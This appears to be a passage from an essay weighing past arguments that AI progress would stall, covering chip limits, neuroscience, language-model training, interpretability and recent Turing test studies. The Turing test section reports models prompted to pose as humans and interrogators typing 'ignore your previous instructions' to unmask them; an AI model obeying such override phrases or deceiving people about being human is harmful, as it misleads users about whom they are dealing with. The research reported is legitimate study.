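On the four questions for scoring a bottleneck argument, the argument about chips scores much like the example of the port with the shallow harbour. The premise was mostly true, and the industry's own forecast for gate length was accurate to within a few years. The conclusion didn't follow, because smaller transistors were not the only source of more computing. Engineers also gained computing by improving chip design, and companies gained even more by spending more money. The slowdown in computing that the argument implied for 2016 to 2026 did not happen, and AI was not slowed by a lack of computing.

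Several of the workarounds can't be repeated for long. Number formats have already gone from 32 bits to 4, Epoch AI expects training runs to reach the longest length that makes economic sense in about 2027, and spending can't grow 3.5 times a year indefinitely. A defender of the argument could say that it was therefore early rather than wrong, but predicting a slowdown from limits on money, time and arithmetic precision is a new argument, with premises that nobody defended in 2016.

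## The claim that AI had to wait for neuroscience

Computing power is useless without software to run on it. In Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014), Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, compared computing power to the marble for a cathedral, which is no use to builders without a design and the skill to carry it out. He thought that robots as intelligent as people would need whole new theories of intelligence and of how minds develop. Other sceptics expected the design for the software to come from brain science, which was far from supplying one.

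### Three routes to the software

The most careful version came from Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, who also paid for a brain research institute in Seattle, and his colleague Mark Greaves. In October 2011 they published an article in *MIT Technology Review* disputing Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. The outline in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) makes the structure clear. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and Allen and Greaves saw three ways to get the software:

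1. Scientists work out in detail how the brain produces intelligence.
2. Engineers duplicate a brain inside a computer.
3. Engineers create something equivalent to a brain from scratch.

They thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045. The obstacle to the first was what they called the "complexity brake": the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more complicated their theories become. Breakthroughs also come irregularly, so nobody could count on brain science to speed up as chips had. Duplicating a brain ran into the same problem, because a scan shows the parts but not how they behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with a bird, whose flight nobody could simulate from a complete diagram of its anatomy. They thought the brake also applied to building AI from scratch, where research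 seemed far from the goal and was not visibly accelerating.

That last step is the weakest. The complexity brake is a claim about how hard things are to understand, so it applies to engineering only if engineers have to understand intelligence before they can build it. AI Impacts also objected that the argument had no numbers. Progress may be slow and the distance long, but without numbers no one can tell whether the work will fall short by a particular year.

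Some readers rejected the argument at once. Cannon (2011) replied on 13 October, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. He had brain scans in mind, so he was defending the second route, which has turned out to be slow. But his general point was sound, and it applies much better to the third route. Walsh still quoted the complexity brake in 2016 as a reason to expect diminishing returns from AI research.

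### Marcus's bet

In his 2015 essay, Marcus also wrote that AI might succeed once machines got bigger and faster, or once learning algorithms improved or developers had even more data. But he bet on a third possibility, that AI would have to wait until people understood "what it is that evolution did" in building the human brain.

His reason was that people seem to be born with powerful expectations about how the world works, called priors, which let them learn from very little data. Marcus thought that large projects with large datasets were not bringing anyone closer to understanding these priors. He asked how many more doublings of processor speed it would take, and whether the earlier ones had produced anything better than programs that look up film times. He wrote that more data had so far produced fast but mediocre machine translation, from programs that could not answer basic questions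 about what they had just translated.

Marcus's claim is stronger than Allen and Greaves's. They allowed that someone could in principle build an intelligent machine without understanding the brain, and only doubted that it would happen soon. Marcus's first two options are both ways of building one without that understanding, and he bet against them. Markoff made a claim about as strong as Marcus's in a single sentence, writing that computers had no good model of human intelligence to simulate.

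Gerald Loeb, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California, compared brain science with astronomy in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (Loeb, 2015). Rockets improved quickly in the twentieth century, but astronomers' estimates of the size of the universe grew faster. Similarly, engineers could soon fit as many transistors on a chip as the brain has neurons, but neuroscientists had found that one neuron does far more than one transistor. Loeb concluded that nobody could say when a machine would match human intelligence. But he also thought that networks of simple, "1950s style neurons" would probably make whole professions obsolete even if nobody improved on them, so he did not take the brain's complexity to mean that AI would be weak.

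### The same premise, without the conclusion

Michael Jordan of Berkeley, one of the most respected machine-learning researchers, separated the two even more clearly. His view of neuroscience was similar to Marcus's. In an interview with Gomes (2014), *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, he said it would take "decades or even hundreds of years" to understand the brain's deep principles. He said nobody knew how neurons store information, what they compute or by what rules.

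But Jordan also said that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, did not draw on any understanding of the brain, and he called the common belief that it did "patently false". Each artificial "neuron" adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes the total through a simple curve. Statisticians had used the same formula, called logistic regression, since the 1950s without thinking of neurons. Artificial neurons lack the spikes that real neurons use to communicate, and they lack branching dendrites. The most successful training method, backpropagation, sends a signal backwards through the network to correct it, and Jordan thought it "pretty clear" that the brain doesn't do this. The only benefit he credited to brain metaphors was that, in the early 1980s, they encouraged computer scientists to think about doing many calculations at once.

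If deep learning was already making progress without neuroscience in 2014, then slow progress in neuroscience was no reason to expect AI to be slow. Anyone who read the interview could have concluded this at the time.

Jordan was not optimistic himself. He expected a "big-data winter" within two to five years, between 2016 and 2019. People would say that "the whole big-data thing came and went", and researchers would struggle for a while to get money for data analysis. His worry was statistical. Suppose a hospital has records of a few thousand patients, with 30 yes-or-no facts about each. Those facts can be combined in about a billion ways, so an analyst who searches freely will find some pattern that matches every heart attack by coincidence. Real databases have far more than 30 facts per record. Jordan thought that companies were promising results without checking for such coincidences,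 and that investors would eventually notice.

The winter Jordan expected did not come. "Big data" went out of fashion as a slogan, but the funding moved to machine learning and grew. Training compute also kept growing fast during the period when he expected resources to be scarce. The statistical problem is real, but neural network developers had a good defence against it. They test a network on data it has not seen before, where coincidences in the training data don't help it.

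Jordan also expected progress to go from narrow to broad, as it had in face recognition and speech. He said that with a billion dollars to spend on language, he might start with questions in a single field such as geography. Developers instead trained language models on text about all subjects at once, including geography. Jordan was right that AI did not need brain science, but he was too pessimistic about how fast it would move. His forecast that engineers would need decades to give guarantees for such systems, as they do for bridges, looks better, since in 2026 no developer can guarantee that a language model's answer is correct.

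### What brain scientists can do in 2026

Europe made the most ambitious attempt at Allen and Greaves's second route. The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 with the aim of simulating a rodent's brain, and in 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, with related goals and a budget of roughly €1 billion over ten years. According to the State of Brain Emulation Report, Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but several of its original goals "proved harder to reach than expected". In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's management, and the organisers then put more effort into shared atlases, software and computing services. The project ended in 2023 without a simulation of a human brain.

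Mapping the brain's wiring has gone better. To make a wiring map, or connectome, researchers cut a brain into very thin slices, photograph each one with an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes. In 2024 an international team published a map of a whole adult female fruit fly brain. A map of the male followed in September 2026, the work of the Janelia Research Campus, Google and partners (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*). Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* covers the nerve cord as well as the brain, so biologists can follow a signal from the eyes to the neurons that control the legs and wings. WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* puts the total at 166,700 neurons.

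Allen's own institute helped map a piece of mouse visual cortex, and its staff now describe copying brains as a matter of when, not if. They call this brain emulation. The executive summary in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* defines a brain emulation as a computational model that matches a brain's biological components and internal causes at a chosen level of detail. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives estimates for several animals.

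| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Computer model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete | Basic models of nearly every neuron |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Basic models of nearly every neuron, with a full emulation perhaps 3 to 8 years away |
| Mouse | 70 million | Part of the visual cortex | Models of some regions, such as a column of 230,000 neurons |
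| Human | 86 billion | Small fragments | Emulation probably a few decades away |

Mapping a whole mouse brain would already be far harder than mapping a fly's. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 to $300 million. Human proofreading would cost another $7 to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. At that rate, proofreading a human brain would cost $9 to $26 trillion. Nobody would spend that much, so mapping a human brain depends on software that makes far fewer mistakes for people to correct.

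A wiring map is also only part of what an emulation needs. It shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one responds or how the connections change as the animal learns. For that, researchers have to record the neurons at work. The State of Brain Emulation Report says researchers have never recorded any animal's full brain at the level of single neurons, and it names data as the main bottleneck. Biologists published a nearly complete map of the roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, but forty years later, critics of the field still complain that there is no convincing digital worm.

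Allen and Greaves, who argued that there was a complexity brake, doubted that brain science was accelerating exponentially. They were too pessimistic about its instruments. By the Allen Institute's figures, the number of neurons that researchers can record at once in small animals has risen about a hundredfold in 25 years, doubling roughly every four years. In The Transmitter's *The State of Neuroscience* (2025), many neuroscientists said their field was changing rapidly because of better tools and larger datasets. Explanations have come more slowly, and most of the questions on Jordan's list are still open. Neuroscientists have no agreed account of how a brain stores a particular fact, how it decides which of its trillions of connections to change after a mistake, or how the cortex produces a sentence.

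The premise was therefore true in 2015 and still is. Brain emulation is also roughly on the schedule Allen and Greaves expected, since "a few decades" from 2026 is after 2045.

### How a language model gets abilities nobody designed

Progress in AI came by the third route, and developers mostly built a training procedure from scratch. They start by choosing an architecture, the pattern of connections in the network. Nearly all language models use some form of the transformer, which researchers at Google invented in 2017 for machine translation. The network's weights (405 billion of them in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) are random at first, so its output is gibberish. Training then repeats one short cycle.

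The developers' software splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds a stretch of them into the network. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the stretch comes from a story about a van driver and ends with "the parcels weighed 4, 7 and 9 kilos, so together they weighed". An untrained network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives each one a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

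The text contains the right answer, "20", so nobody has to grade the network's prediction. If the network gave the correct token a probability p, the error is −ln p. The error is 11.5 for a probability of 1 in 100,000, about 0.1 for 90%, and zero for 100%.

**Adjust the weights.** Backpropagation works out, for every weight in the network, how much the error would change if that weight were slightly larger. The software then moves each weight a tiny step in the direction that reduces the error:

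new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error for that weight)

Training a language model takes many rounds. In each round, the software processes millions of tokens and improves the model's predictions very slightly. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens.

Developers don't specify arithmetic in any of these steps. But text contains far more sums than a network could memorise one by one, and a network that has some way of adding will predict them better than one that only remembers common phrases. When small changes to the weights happen to produce something like addition, training keeps and strengthens them. The same applies to grammar, the rules of a programming language, and working out who in a story knows what. Developers choose the goal of predicting text, and these abilities develop because they help the network do this.

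Researchers have observed this in small models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed transformers with at most two layers, which are small enough to study in detail, and found components they called induction heads. If "Mrs Okonkwo" appears early in a text and "Mrs" appears again later, an induction head finds the earlier place and raises the probability of "Okonkwo". This lets a model use patterns in the text it is given, even when they involve names that were not in its training data. Induction heads developed during training without anyone programming them, and only in the two-layer models.

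A model trained only to predict text will continue a question with more questions as readily as with an answer, so developers train it further on feedback. They show it good answers that people have written. They also ask people to choose the better of two answers, train a second network to predict those choices, and adjust the language model until its answers score well on that network's predictions. For mathematics and programming, they let the model attempt a problem many times, check the results automatically, and make the steps of the successful attempts more probable. This last method accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning.

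No stage uses findings about the brain or a theory of what intelligence is. Breeders worked in a similar way for thousands of years. They knew nothing about genes, but they could see which cow gave the most milk and breed from her.

### What the builders understand

AI developers know the architecture of their systems exactly, because they chose it. They also understand the training procedure and can predict fairly well how much the error will fall if they use more data and computing. But they mostly cannot explain how the finished network does what it does. Elhage and colleagues wrote that even years after a model is trained, its creators and users routinely discover abilities they had not known about.

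Interpretability research tries to close this gap, but two of its leading teams have recently lowered their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) announced that a team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety work that can produce useful results within about 18 months. It has had more success in translating a model's internal activity into text, but does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

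Other researchers are more hopeful. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field gave up too early because it misread its best-known evidence. Early researchers found a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded both to cats and to the fronts of cars, and took it as a sign that networks pack unrelated ideas together, which would make single neurons nearly meaningless. Cammarata says that the neuron detects a V shape common to both, and that most neurons are now understandable even in models with trillions of weights. He calls this a working hypothesis, but *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford thought it little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, put the share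 of the best models' workings that anyone understands at less than 0.01%.

The sceptics' link from brain science to AI fails whether Hilton or Cammarata is right, because it assumed that people would understand how an intelligent system works before they built one. If Hilton is right, people have built systems that can find new mathematical proofs while understanding almost nothing about how those systems work inside. If Cammarata is right, people are starting to understand them, but only some years after building them.

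These difficulties do support the premise. Researchers can read every weight in an artificial network, record every neuron at every step, change any part and rerun it as often as they like, yet they still struggle to explain how it works. Neuroscientists have nothing close to that access to a living brain, and even a perfect recording of one might leave most of it unexplained. Allen and Greaves were probably right that intelligence is very hard to understand, but they were wrong to think that building it would be just as hard.

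### What AI did take from the brain

A defender of the claim can point out that Jordan exaggerated, and that several of AI's basic ideas came from brain science. In 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed the artificial neuron, a simplified mathematical version of a real one, and showed that networks of these neurons could carry out logical operations. The formula may match one from statistics, but researchers interested in brains were the ones who connected such units into networks and kept working on them through decades of poor results.

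Convolutional networks borrowed a more specific idea from neuroscience. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that single neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles in small patches of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in an artificial network in 1980, and Yann LeCun and others later trained similar networks with backpropagation. A convolutional network applies the same small detector to every part of an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each place. These networks produced the advances in image recognition that started the current AI boom. They are the best example of what Marcus had in mind, because engineers deliberately built in a structure that had evolved in the brain.

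Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and repeats those that bring rewards, came partly from psychologists' experiments on how animals learn. Ideas also moved from computer science to neuroscience. Computer scientists developed a method in which the system learns from the difference between the reward it predicted and the reward it got, and in the 1990s neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal almost exactly that difference.

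AI did borrow these ideas, but researchers had them long before 2015. Marcus's claim was that AI would have to wait for more neuroscience, and the main advances since then did not come from neuroscience. The transformer came from work on translation, and the rest came mostly from larger models, more text and more feedback. Even the idea borrowed from the cat's visual cortex has become less necessary. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained a transformer on images with almost none of the built-in structure of a convolutional network. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but as well or better when trained on 300 million. The built-in structure helped when data was scarce, but enough data made up for its absence, so Marcus's second option had replaced part of his third.

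Some scientists think the next advances will again depend on the brain. In 2023 Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and a large group of colleagues that included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, called for more research in what they named NeuroAI. They argued that machines are good at games and language but poor at things a mouse can do, such as finding their way through an unfamiliar place and coping with surprises. In their view, engineers should study how animals do these things, because the abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while language evolved in very little time. The Allen Institute also hopes that brain emulation will lead to AI that learns faster and uses less energy.

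This is a reasonable research programme, and it may well succeed. But the claim that neuroscience could help with robots, or make AI cheaper to run, is much weaker than the claim that AI has to wait for it. Developers are also working on the same problems with more data and simulated practice, so a better robot in 2030 would support the NeuroAI position only if its designers had got the decisive idea from an animal. People still need far less data than language models to learn a language, which suggests that brains contain something worth copying, but this doesn't show that a machine has to have it.

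Another defence is that language models are not the kind of intelligence the sceptics meant. They do differ from brains. The State of Brain Emulation Report's *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* describes modern AI architectures as "fundamentally different" from brains despite the shared vocabulary. Max Schons, who led that report, told the Allen Institute that language models are brain simulators only in the sense that they replicate some human behaviour. But this difference is the best evidence against the claim that AI had to wait for neuroscience. If machines so unlike brains can write software and prove theorems, then those tasks don't require a brain-like design. Someone may still reserve the word "thinking" for systems that work as people do. By that definition AI does have to wait for neuroscience, but the claim then doesn't predict what machines will be able to do in the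 meantime. Loeb was open about this in 2015, when he wrote that neuroscientists had been "moving the goalposts of real intelligence" while engineers counted transistors.

### How the three versions come out

Between 2016 and 2026, a single kind of network learned to do work in dozens of fields. Understanding of the brain advanced over the same period, but without the breakthrough that was supposed to be necessary before AI could become much less narrow. The claim that AI had to wait for that breakthrough is therefore false for language, mathematics and programming.

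Allen and Greaves's arguments have held up best. They listed the route that worked, and their doubts about understanding or copying the brain by 2045 still look reasonable. They were wrong about how the third route would go because they expected engineering to slow down as they had seen science do.

Marcus's bet is harder to settle because it is about "solving" AI, which he does not think anyone has done. He could still win if the abilities AI still lacks turn out to need something that only the study of human minds can provide. But he was wrong in 2015 when he wrote that the first two options were not bringing machines "appreciably closer" to processing natural language. Bigger machines, better algorithms and more data produced models that can translate a page and answer questions about it.

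## The claim that no machine could pass for human in conversation

The best-known measure of AI was the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a person. After more than sixty years no program had passed it, and many people took this as a sign that human-level AI was far off. Marcus added to this argument in 2015 when he complained that phone assistants were hardly better than ELIZA. Language models have since passed several versions of the test, and people now disagree about what that means.

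### What Turing proposed

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, described the test in a 1950 paper. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both. The man tries to pass as the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator get it right. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) returns to these original rules, but most researchers now run a simpler version, in which a person and a machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

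The test looked hard because the interrogator can ask about anything. Turing's examples included poetry, chess and arithmetic. A machine that could pass as human on any subject would apparently need to know and reason about almost everything, which is close to the definition of human-level AI.

Turing predicted in the 1950 paper that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. He said on BBC radio in 1952 that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine passed. The forecasts are compatible, because the first describes a machine that judges still identify most of the time. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of chatbots that imitate particular people, stresses that the five minutes and the 70% were not Turing's criterion for passing. Some later contests used them as the criterion anyway.

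### Chatbots before language models

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the mid-1960s. It looked for keywords in what the user typed and filled in a prepared reply. Someone who mentioned a brother might get "Tell me more about your family." The program had no information about brothers or families, but some users treated it as a real therapist. People still call this tendency the ELIZA effect.

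From 1991 to 2019 the annual Loebner Prize gave several thousand dollars to the chatbot that imitated people best. It also offered $25,000 for fooling half the judges in a three-player game, and $100,000 for passing a version that required a robot body. The organisers tried conversations of 5 to 25 minutes, but according to Temtsin and colleagues, nobody won either of the larger prizes.

In June 2014 the organisers of another contest, held for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, announced that a chatbot named Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had fooled a third of the judges in five-minute conversations. The organisers had set the threshold at 30%, a figure from Turing's forecast for 2000, so a chatbot could pass even if most judges recognised it as a machine.

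Critics also objected that the programmers had made Goostman a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in a second language, which gave judges a reason to forgive odd grammar and ignorance. Kastrenakes reported in *Google futurist Ray Kurzweil and other experts say chatbot didn't pass Turing* that many prominent people in technology rejected the claim that it had passed the Turing test. One of them was Kurzweil, who had bet money that a machine would pass by 2029. He published his own conversation with the program, which had not impressed him.

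The critics were right, and a sceptic in 2015 could build a good argument on this record. Programmers had been writing chatbots for fifty years, and computers had become enormously faster and cheaper, yet the best chatbots still relied on tricks much like ELIZA's. Conversation draws on nearly every human ability, so if that much extra computing had brought so little progress in it, there was little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

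### Two experiments with five-minute conversations

Chatbots based on language models were much harder to spot. In 2023 more than 1.5 million people played an online game in which they chatted for two minutes with a stranger and guessed whether it was a person. When the stranger was a machine, they were right only 60% of the time. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), judges each talked to one partner for five minutes. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22% of the time, but judged real people to be human more often than either.

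A score of 54% is hard to interpret in a test with a single partner, because a trusting judge can call everyone human. Turing's three-player game avoids this problem because the interrogator knows that exactly one of the other two players is a machine and can compare them directly. In earlier three-player tests with older language models, interrogators had caught the machine more than 90% of the time.

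In March 2025, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first passes in a three-player game. The two cognitive scientists ran the same experiment twice, first with 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, then with 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. They published their hypotheses beforehand, so they couldn't choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness, with partners and machines assigned at random. The interrogator wrote to both witnesses in separate chat windows for up to five minutes, then judged which one was human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, and a typical game contained only eight messages.

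The researchers tested three language models and ELIZA. Before each conversation, the language model received one of two prompts, or sets of written instructions. Both prompts told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules and some recent news. The longer prompt also gave it the persona of a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang.

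*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) is the journal version and gives the full results. The numbers below are the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 405B with the persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
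| LLaMa 3.1 405B without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

An interrogator guessing at random would pick the machine as the human 50% of the time. If a machine scores well below that, interrogators can often tell it is a machine. At 50% they can't tell which witness is human, and most researchers count that as a pass. GPT-4.5 scored well above 50% with the persona, so interrogators found it more convincing than the real people it competed against.

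A score of 50% could also mean that the interrogators weren't trying. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this, and the same interrogators correctly identified the human in about three out of four games when the other witness was ELIZA. LLaMa's result is less certain than GPT-4.5's. It won 49 of 108 games among the students, which is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 55%, so the students may have been able to detect it slightly more often than chance.

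### Why the prompt mattered so much

The persona raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73%. Developers train language models to be polite, well-informed assistants, and interrogators looked for those traits as signs of a machine. Some of their most accurate verdicts came when they judged a witness human because the witness didn't know something, so a model has to hide much of what it knows to pass.

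GPT-4.5's persona, like Goostman's, was a young character with an excuse for short or careless answers. Temtsin and colleagues object to such excuses in the earlier test of GPT-4, where the model was prompted to be sassy and bad at maths. But Goostman persuaded only a third of its judges, while interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over a real person nearly three times out of four.

Jones and Bergen argue that needing a prompt doesn't disqualify a model, since ELIZA also followed human-written instructions. This seems right, but the prompt affects how to read the scores. They had picked this persona after trying five prompts and seven models, while the human witnesses got no such instructions. They suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. The 73% score is therefore best read as evidence that the model could pass, not that it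 was more human than people.

Interrogators also made the test easier for the machines than Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about feelings, opinions or experiences in half. In only 12% did they ask about knowledge or reasoning. The interrogators who did best typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few people tried this. Some interrogators took ELIZA for the human because it was unhelpful, and one wrote "I don't think AI would be so rude".

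### Longer and stricter tests

Because five minutes split between two witnesses is short, Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 15-minute games, using 205 people from Prolific and 396 games. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. LLaMa did as well as it had in the short games, although the conversations contained nearly three times as many messages. GPT-5's lead over real people was only borderline statistically significant.

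The result isn't confined to English either. *Cultural Competence in Context: A Large Language Model Passes the Turing Test in Finland* (2026) reports a pass in a three-player test held in Finnish in May 2026, with 66 registered participants and models from OpenAI.

Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result. They argue that nobody had followed Turing's instructions properly. Their main points are that Turing set no time limit for the game itself and that he compared the machine with a man imitating a woman. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, they ran 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo and 37 with a man imitating a woman, and let the interrogators take as long as they liked. The interrogators identified the machine in 36 of its 37 games, but were right in only 16 of the games with a man imitating a woman.

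They suspect that machines passed earlier tests because the time limits were short, but their data don't support this well. The average game against the machine lasted about 14 minutes, slightly less than the games in which GPT-5 passed, and they found no significant link between a game's length and whether the interrogator was right. The model and its prompt are more likely explanations for the different result. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and its prompt told it to answer in formal language, in no more than two sentences, while making frequent grammatical errors, which is an odd way for a student to chat.

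The comparison game with a man and a woman is still useful because it gives a number for Turing's original pass mark. Interrogators misidentified the man and the woman in 57% of games, so by Turing's rule a machine should fool them about that often. GPT-4.5's 73% is comfortably above that mark, GPT-5's 59% is just above it, and LLaMa's 56% is just below it. The comparison is rough because the participants were different people and 37 games is a small sample.

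Passing for human is harder for machines in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people correctly judged 84% of the spoken dialogues between a person and a machine. A system that speaks has to get pauses, tone and timing right as well as words, and the systems in that study did not.

No one has reported a three-player test with judges chosen for their skill at spotting machines. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, people who knew more about language models or frequently used chatbots did no better than the rest. But Jones and Bergen suggest future tests with expert interrogators, games of an hour or more, rewards for correct answers, and practice with feedback. Any of these could make the machines fail again, at least for a while.

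### Clues that people miss

A machine can pass because its text really is like a person's, or because the judges overlook the differences. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that separates these two explanations. People and language models answered questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings, which psychologists use to test how well someone understands other minds. More than 3,800 human interrogators then saw a human answer and a machine answer, one after the other, and said which was which. There was no conversation, so this is not a Turing test in the usual sense.

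Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy on a scale where zero means guessing. When people had to find the human answer, they scored 1.10 against GPT-4. Against GPT-5 they scored 0.27, which means they were right only a little more than half the time. They did better against GPT-5 when asked to find the machine's answer instead, scoring 0.77.

GPT-5 also played the interrogator and scored about 2 on both tasks, which corresponds to being right on well over four-fifths of the pairs. Most human readers missed differences that even a simple statistical model could detect. Using only features such as length, typing errors and punctuation, the model could separate GPT-5's answers from people's 92.5% of the time.

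So GPT-5 does not write exactly as people do, and the result of a Turing test depends partly on how observant the judges are. But the most useful clues were that GPT-5 used more punctuation, repeated itself more and made fewer typing errors. These are poor evidence about intelligence, and a developer could probably remove them.

### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

The strictest well-known version of the test comes from a 2002 bet between Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, and Kurzweil. Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet $20,000 that one would. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the money goes to the winner's chosen charity. KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules.

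A committee of three people picks three judges and three human competitors whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and all three people by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in total. The judges then say whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and rank the four from least to most human. The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges take it for a human.
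- Its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

These terms are far more demanding than those of any experiment so far. An interview with one candidate lasts two hours, whereas Jones and Bergen's interrogators divided 15 minutes between two witnesses. The committee can also choose judges who know how language models go wrong. The Daily Dot explained in 2014 that Goostman's five-minute chats fell far short of these terms. Kurzweil agreed, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

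The prediction in *Bet 1* (Kapor, 2002) has three years left to run, and the bet's page showed no winner in April 2026. In October 2025 the forecasting website Metaculus gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass on the bet's terms before 2030 (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?*). That seems reasonable, though someone still has to organise and pay for the interviews.

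Kurzweil may win his bet, but for a different reason than the one he gave. He expected machines to pass because scientists would reverse-engineer the human brain. The models that have passed the shorter tests learned from text instead, and building them didn't require knowing how a brain holds a conversation.

### What people think a pass means

Some researchers think the passes help to show that human-level AI has arrived. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* that February. They are four professors of philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science at the University of California San Diego. Their comment opens with Turing's game and GPT-4.5's result. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial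 systems that "are generally intelligent". They also give their own account of general intelligence and argue that critics hold machines to standards that people don't meet.

Jones and Bergen suggest only that their data show how humanlike a machine seems, and that intelligence is one part of this. In 1950 a machine that could do arithmetic and discuss chess would have seemed human. Now people expect machines to be good at such things, so interrogators look for personality and slang instead. What the test measures has therefore changed with what interrogators expect of people and of machines, even though the rules have not.

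In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) separates three questions: whether a model has passed for human, whether it did so in the right way, and whether it is intelligent. He thinks the first has no single answer because there are many tests and two kinds of judge. A "credulous" judge has a friendly conversation and notices nothing wrong. An "incredulous" judge is an expert who probes for particular abilities, such as making plans, taking the initiative or caring whether a statement is true. In January 2026, he wrote that language models satisfied credulous judges but not incredulous ones. He compares the test to a television cooking contest, where the winner depends on the judges' tastes as well as on the food.

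In his view, how a system produces its answers doesn't matter to the judge, who sees only the answers. He also thinks it matters less whether language models are really intelligent than whether people treat them as intelligent, since people who do may trust answers they should check. Jones has a similar worry. He says in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans in a classic Turing test* that it is "relatively easy" to prompt a model to pass, so people should be less sure that a stranger online is human.

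Others want a harder test before they draw any conclusion. Temtsin and colleagues think it was premature to announce that a machine had passed the Turing test. In The Batch's *New Year Special!* (2026), AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a new "Turing-AGI Test" to find out whether AGI had arrived.

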